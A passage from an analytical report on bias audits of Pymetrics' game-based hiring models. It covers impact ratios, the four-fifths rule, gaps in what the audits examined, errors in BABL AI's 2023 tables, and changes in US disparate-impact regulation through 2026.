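The decision tree model was the fairest, with a significantly higher impact ratio than the others at the 80th percentile, but its recall was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the original. The extra trees model was about as fair as the original and had slightly better recall. In the audit report, Wilson and colleagues suggest that extra trees "may be the best choice", but caution that the result may not hold for other datasets. In the FAccT paper, they write that no alternative outperformed the original on fairness or predictive performance. That fits these results only if they meant that no model was clearly better on both, or if they considered the differences too small to count.

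The differences in recall may well be too small to support a conclusion. If this client's in-group had the usual 50 to 100 players, extra trees correctly identified only one or two more people than the original model, and the decision tree four to seven fewer. The experiment was also not a search for the fairest model each method could produce, because the models were chosen for being closest to the original in performance.

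All the data experiments concern one client engagement. They show that median imputation did little harm in that case, but the result could differ for a job with another in-group and other features in the model.

### Chance and the impact ratio

Two statistical problems affect the ratio itself. Wilson and colleagues discuss neither, and the figures here are illustrative calculations, not results of the audit.

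An impact ratio measured on a sample is an estimate, and Pymetrics compares only that estimate with 0.8, not its confidence interval. If each racial or ethnic group had 2,000 players, roughly what an even split of this bias group would give, and pass rates ranged from 27% to 33%, the ratio would be 27 ÷ 33, or 0.82. The model would meet the four-fifths rule, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.74 to 0.90, so the data would also be compatible with a model that fails. The whole interval would lie above 0.8 only if the lowest pass rate were at least about 29%, which gives a ratio of 0.88.

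Using the same bias group for both the search and the final score makes this worse. With the sampling error in the example, a model whose true ratio is 0.76 has about a one in six chance of scoring 0.8 or higher, and testing it again on the same players gives the same lucky result. The effect is smaller than it would be for unrelated models because the candidates share many features. Chance can also work against a model, because the ratio compares whichever groups happen to score lowest and highest, which tends to exaggerate the gap between them.

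The auditors' seven versions of the bias group do not solve the problem, because they contain the same people with different values filled in. Pymetrics could solve it by searching for a model on one part of the bias group and testing the chosen model on the rest. Luck in the search would then not affect the final score, though the smaller test sample would widen the confidence interval.

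## What the audit did not examine, and what later evidence shows

Wilson and colleagues published a list of what they left out of the audit, and their statement that Pymetrics passed is subject to those exclusions. They agreed on some exclusions with the company before starting. They made others because they lacked the expertise or data, and they gave no reason for a few.

| What the auditors left out | Reason |
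|---|---|
| Whether the four-fifths rule and the impact ratio are the right test of fairness | Agreed with Pymetrics |
| The choice of gender, racial and ethnic categories | Agreed with Pymetrics |
| Combined groups, such as Black women | Agreed with Pymetrics |
| Pymetrics' decision to test for fairness only after training | Agreed with Pymetrics |
| Whether the games measure abilities or predict job performance | Beyond the auditors' expertise |
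| Four new games testing numerical and logical reasoning | No data |
| Models customised for a client | Not covered by an audit of the standard process |
| Back-testing on real applicants | None given |
| Data privacy and computer security | None given |

The first exclusion is reasonable because the audit tested a specific claim, and Pymetrics claimed only to meet the four-fifths rule. Testing after training also had a practical justification, because the alternatives require demographic data that clients often won't disclose.

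The exclusion of customised models matters more to employers. Wilson and colleagues write that customising can mean adding or removing game features, changing which demographic groups the test covers, or replacing the four-fifths rule. They don't report how many clients ask for this, so an employer who wants to rely on the audit would first need to find out whether its model is standard.

### Combined groups, age and disability

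A model can meet the four-fifths rule for gender and for race separately but fail it for a combination of the two. For example, in four groups of equal size, Black men and white women might pass at 55%, white men at 50% and Black women at 40%. Men would then pass at 52.5% overall and women at 47.5%, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratio between Black and white applicants would be the same. But Black women would pass at 73% of the rate of the highest groups, below the rule's 80% threshold.

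The auditors could have calculated these ratios, because the bias group's data included both gender and race. An even split of its 10,786 players would have put about 1,000 in each of the ten combined groups. In the joint paper, Wilson and colleagues give a legal reason for not doing so: US regulators did not recognise combined groups, so choosing a less accurate model to benefit those groups could invite a legal dispute. Pymetrics had been interested in exploring the question.

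That argument is about choosing a model and doesn't explain why the auditors could not measure the gaps in a model Pymetrics had already chosen. Measuring them might have been awkward for the company, since a bad result would have been on record with no legally safe way to fix it. The law has also changed. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point to recent court rulings and to newer laws, including one in California, that explicitly protect combinations of characteristics.

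The audit also did not examine age or disability. The four-fifths rule and Pymetrics' claim cover only race, sex and ethnic group, although other federal laws protect older and disabled workers. Age, a tremor or poor eyesight could plausibly change how someone plays a computer game. Pymetrics built in adjustments for colour-blindness and dyslexia, but the auditors don't report testing them. An impact ratio would be a crude test for disability anyway, because disabilities vary so much that an average across all disabled applicants could hide the fact that one of them cannot play a particular game.

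### Who is in the bias group

The reliability of the fairness test depends on how closely the bias group resembles the people who will apply for the job. The auditors could not check this directly because they did not know who Pymetrics' earlier clients were and had no information about the race or gender of players who had skipped the demographic survey. They identified two possible distortions: some groups may skip the survey more often than others, and the pool contains only people who applied for the kinds of jobs past clients offered.

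On the first problem, Pymetrics gave Wilson and colleagues an internal study to supplement its reported survey completion rate of over 75%. Four clients had shared demographic data on a total of about 40,000 applicants, and Pymetrics could match roughly 5,600 of them to its own records. Across clients and demographic groups, people were more likely to disclose their demographics to Pymetrics than to the client. Wilson and colleagues found "some reassurance" in the study but thought that only ethnographic research among job seekers could settle the matter. One reason for caution is that the comparison reveals little about people who disclosed to neither Pymetrics nor the client.

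On the second problem, Pymetrics reported that its players came from 191 countries, with about 40% from the United States. It also reported that its 600 or more client engagements between January and October 2020 covered 16 of the 23 major groups and 35 of the 98 minor groups in O*NET, a US government classification of occupations.

These figures show that the pool is broad, but not that a particular bias group resembles a particular set of applicants. Pymetrics only sometimes matches players by region, and neither document mentions matching by occupation. The "Asian" players in an English-language bias group could therefore include many people in Singapore or India, who may not play like Asian American applicants for a warehouse job in Ohio.

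The auditors rely on back-testing to address this concern, but they did not audit it. The joint paper describes it as continuous in one passage and annual in another. If it is annual, a biased model could screen applicants for a year before anyone noticed.

Under the work plan in Northeastern University's contract, the auditors were to query Pymetrics' database and verify a random draw of players. Pymetrics was to give them five held-out sets of real candidates' data and walk them through its internal review of models, which typically takes place after 12 months of use. Neither published document reports results from any of these steps or explains what happened to them. An auditor repeating the work should restore them, particularly the random draw, which would at least have shown whether Pymetrics selects the bias group as it claims.

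### Whether the games predict job performance

A model that selected applicants by coin toss would have an impact ratio close to 1 and would meet the four-fifths rule. A good ratio is therefore not evidence that a model selects people who will do the job well.

The accuracy figures in the audit report don't supply that evidence either, because they measure how well a model separates a client's high performers from past players in general. A bank's best analysts may differ from those players in education, age or familiarity with computers, and a model could learn those differences without learning what makes an analyst good. A stronger test would be to score applicants, hire some regardless of their scores, and compare the scores with their later performance.

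In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that audits of hiring software often address a narrow question that the developer sets in advance, usually whether the software is biased across legally protected groups. They cite the Pymetrics audit as an example. They say auditors should also examine what a developer claims its tool can reveal about people, and whether that claim is sound. They propose a matrix for doing this and fill it in for Pymetrics using public information. They state the product's assumption as "gameplay is a predictor of job success" and trace it to eugenics through the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

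The link to eugenics is the weaker part of their case. Ability testing does have that history, but the history can't show whether a game predicts performance in a particular job. Pymetrics also trains a separate model for each role, so it does not need to assume that people can be ranked on a single innate ability.

The criticism of the audit's scope is harder to answer. Wilson and colleagues state that they did not investigate validity, and Wilson told HR Brew that he didn't feel "entirely qualified" to because he is not a cognitive scientist. That is a good reason for computer scientists not to assess validity themselves, but Pymetrics or the university could have added a psychologist to the team. HireVue hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to assess validity alongside ORCAA's audit of bias.

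Some of the work did not require a psychologist. Sloane and colleagues point out that a tool that is said to measure a stable trait should give stable results, and that outsiders can test whether it does. For Pymetrics, they could have the same people play the games twice and compare their scores. If many people moved from "Highly Recommended" to "Not Recommended", the model could hardly be measuring a stable trait.

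The auditors saw a confidential presentation of Pymetrics' validation results and urged the company to publish them. They thought laboratory studies of the games were a weak basis for predicting performance at work, and suggested larger studies using the performance data that Pymetrics collects from clients. Frida Polli told HR Brew in 2022 that a validation study was under review for publication.

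The Uniform Guidelines generally require proof of validity only where there is adverse impact, so an employer whose model meets the four-fifths rule may never have to show that the model works. Applicants might also care about differential validity, where scores predict performance better for some groups than for others. For example, a model could pass equal shares of two groups while choosing well from one and almost at random from the other.

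### The 2023 audit of real applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit must include impact ratios for combined groups, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

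*Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the auditing company BABL AI, covers the Pymetrics games under this law. BABL AI addressed the report to Pymetrics's new owner, Harver, which sells hiring software. The data came from people who applied for jobs during 2022, so the results bear on the question the Northeastern team left open by excluding back-testing.

All the published ratios are above 0.8. Black applicants passed at 0.915 times the rate of white applicants, the lowest ratio for any single racial or ethnic group. The results for combined groups use white women, who had a pass rate of 59.8%, as the benchmark:

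| Group | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 57.4% | 0.960 |
| Hispanic women | 57.0% | 0.953 |
| Black women | 56.3% | 0.942 |
| Hispanic men | 54.6% | 0.914 |
| Black men | 53.0% | 0.887 |
| Asian men | 52.4% | 0.877 |
| Asian women | 52.1% | 0.871 |

Black women did better than Black men, and the largest gaps affected Asian applicants. Native American women had the highest pass rate, 66.7%, but Pymetrics left them out of the ratios, as the law allows, because they made up less than 2% of the data. Measured against them, Asian women would have a ratio of 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The exclusion is defensible because the data included only 729 Native American women, but without it the lowest ratio would fall below the threshold.

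The labels for men and women in the published gender table are almost certainly swapped. That table lists 197,821 men and 250,692 women, but the men in the combined table add up to 237,416, which is more than the gender table's total for men. The pass rates also point to a swap, since the combined figures give about 54.7% for men and 56.2% for women, the reverse of the gender table. Correcting the labels leaves the ratio at 0.975 but makes men the group with the lower pass rate.

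The second error affects the race figures. The race table includes people who stated their race but not their gender. The number who passed, however, matches the combined table, which excludes those people. It appears that they all went into the total and none into the passes, as if every one of them had failed. Leaving them out changes the ratios:

| Compared with white applicants | Published ratio | Recalculated ratio |
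|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.971 | 0.95 |
| Black | 0.915 | 0.94 |
| Asian | 0.917 | 0.89 |

The ratio for Black applicants rises because a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants had left out their gender. Neither error brings a ratio below 0.8. BABL AI gave the tables a "PASS", although an auditor could have found both errors by adding up the columns.

BABL AI worked more like a financial auditor than the Northeastern team did. Pymetrics ran the tests, and BABL AI interviewed staff, watched some of the procedures and inspected samples of the data before giving an opinion on the company's results. It does not report reading the source code. Its lead auditors hold the ForHumanity certification that Ryan Carrier wanted auditors to have, but they examined the software less closely than the Northeastern academics, who were not certified.

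In the tests, a score of 50 or more counted as a pass. They did not cover the stricter cut-off of 70 that marks "Highly Recommended" applicants. If scores followed bell curves with equal spread across groups, the ratio of 0.871 for Asian women would fall to about 0.81 at that cut-off, but the pooled scores of many models may not follow such curves.

The tables leave out another 200,486 people, roughly three in ten of the total, because their race and gender were unknown. This is probably a smaller weakness than that share suggests. Assuming their racial mix was the same as everyone else's, the overall Black ratio would drop below 0.8 only if fewer than about 30% of the Black applicants among them passed. Among Black applicants who answered the survey, 55% passed.

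BABL AI also lists age, disability and seven other protected characteristics for which Pymetrics measured no impact. Validity was not part of the audit.

### What pooled results can hide

The most serious limitation of the 2023 figures is that they combine all the models Pymetrics used that year for employers with a presence in New York. Suppose one model passes 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, while a second passes 60% and 50%. The first model's ratio is 0.67, which fails. If both models assess the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rates are 50% and 55%, and the ratio of 0.91 passes. A passing pooled ratio shows that the models did not systematically fail on real applicants, but one or more of them still could have.

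Applicants to a particular employer therefore learn little from the results. The media company Paramount hosts the 2023 summary on its website, but the figures don't show how Paramount's own model treated its applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues found the same problem across 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under Local Law 144 by November 2024. The law allows an employer to rely on an audit that uses none of the employer's own data. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several users of HireVue's tools appeared to have published results from the same analysis.

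The researchers also calculated how far missing demographic data could change the ratios. If everyone with unknown demographics belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If they had the same demographic mix as everyone else, 28% could. The researchers made the first assumption deliberately extreme and accept that it is unlikely to hold.

One auditor issued "pass" verdicts, for which Gerchick and colleagues cite two BABL AI reports. They found no published audit by that auditor that ended in a "fail". They were also unaware of any enforcement action by the city. More than half of the audits nevertheless contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so the pooled Pymetrics figures compare well with those of other products.

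Harver has continued the audits. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (17 July 2025) covers the same games under the name Soft Skills Platform. In its introduction to the summary, Harver calls the tools "fair and unbiased". Such an audit cannot establish that, and in 2023 BABL AI explicitly declined to certify the product as "bias-free". BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (November 2025) appears to cover a different product, which scores personality, cognitive ability and job skills, rather than the Pymetrics games.

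### The four-fifths rule in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against the rule that Pymetrics chose. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion on the Uniform Guidelines, and in June the office issued one against them. When the Justice Department announced the opinion, it claimed that the EEOC's guidelines had "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination".

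The EEOC then planned to withdraw its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal would not bind the other agencies that apply the Guidelines. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that one of them, the federal government's personnel office, had already dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, with limited effect on private employers.

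Disparate-impact liability does not depend on the Guidelines, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their results. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises former agency leaders' objections to the Justice Department's reasoning. They object that it relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it leaves out how the majority resolved the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

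If courts adopted the department's view, the validity of the games would be even less likely to be tested in court. Mondaq reports that selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related, leaving employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". A vendor could then face little federal pressure to measure group differences or to show that its games predict performance. New York's law would still require the measurement, but it has never required proof that the games predict performance.
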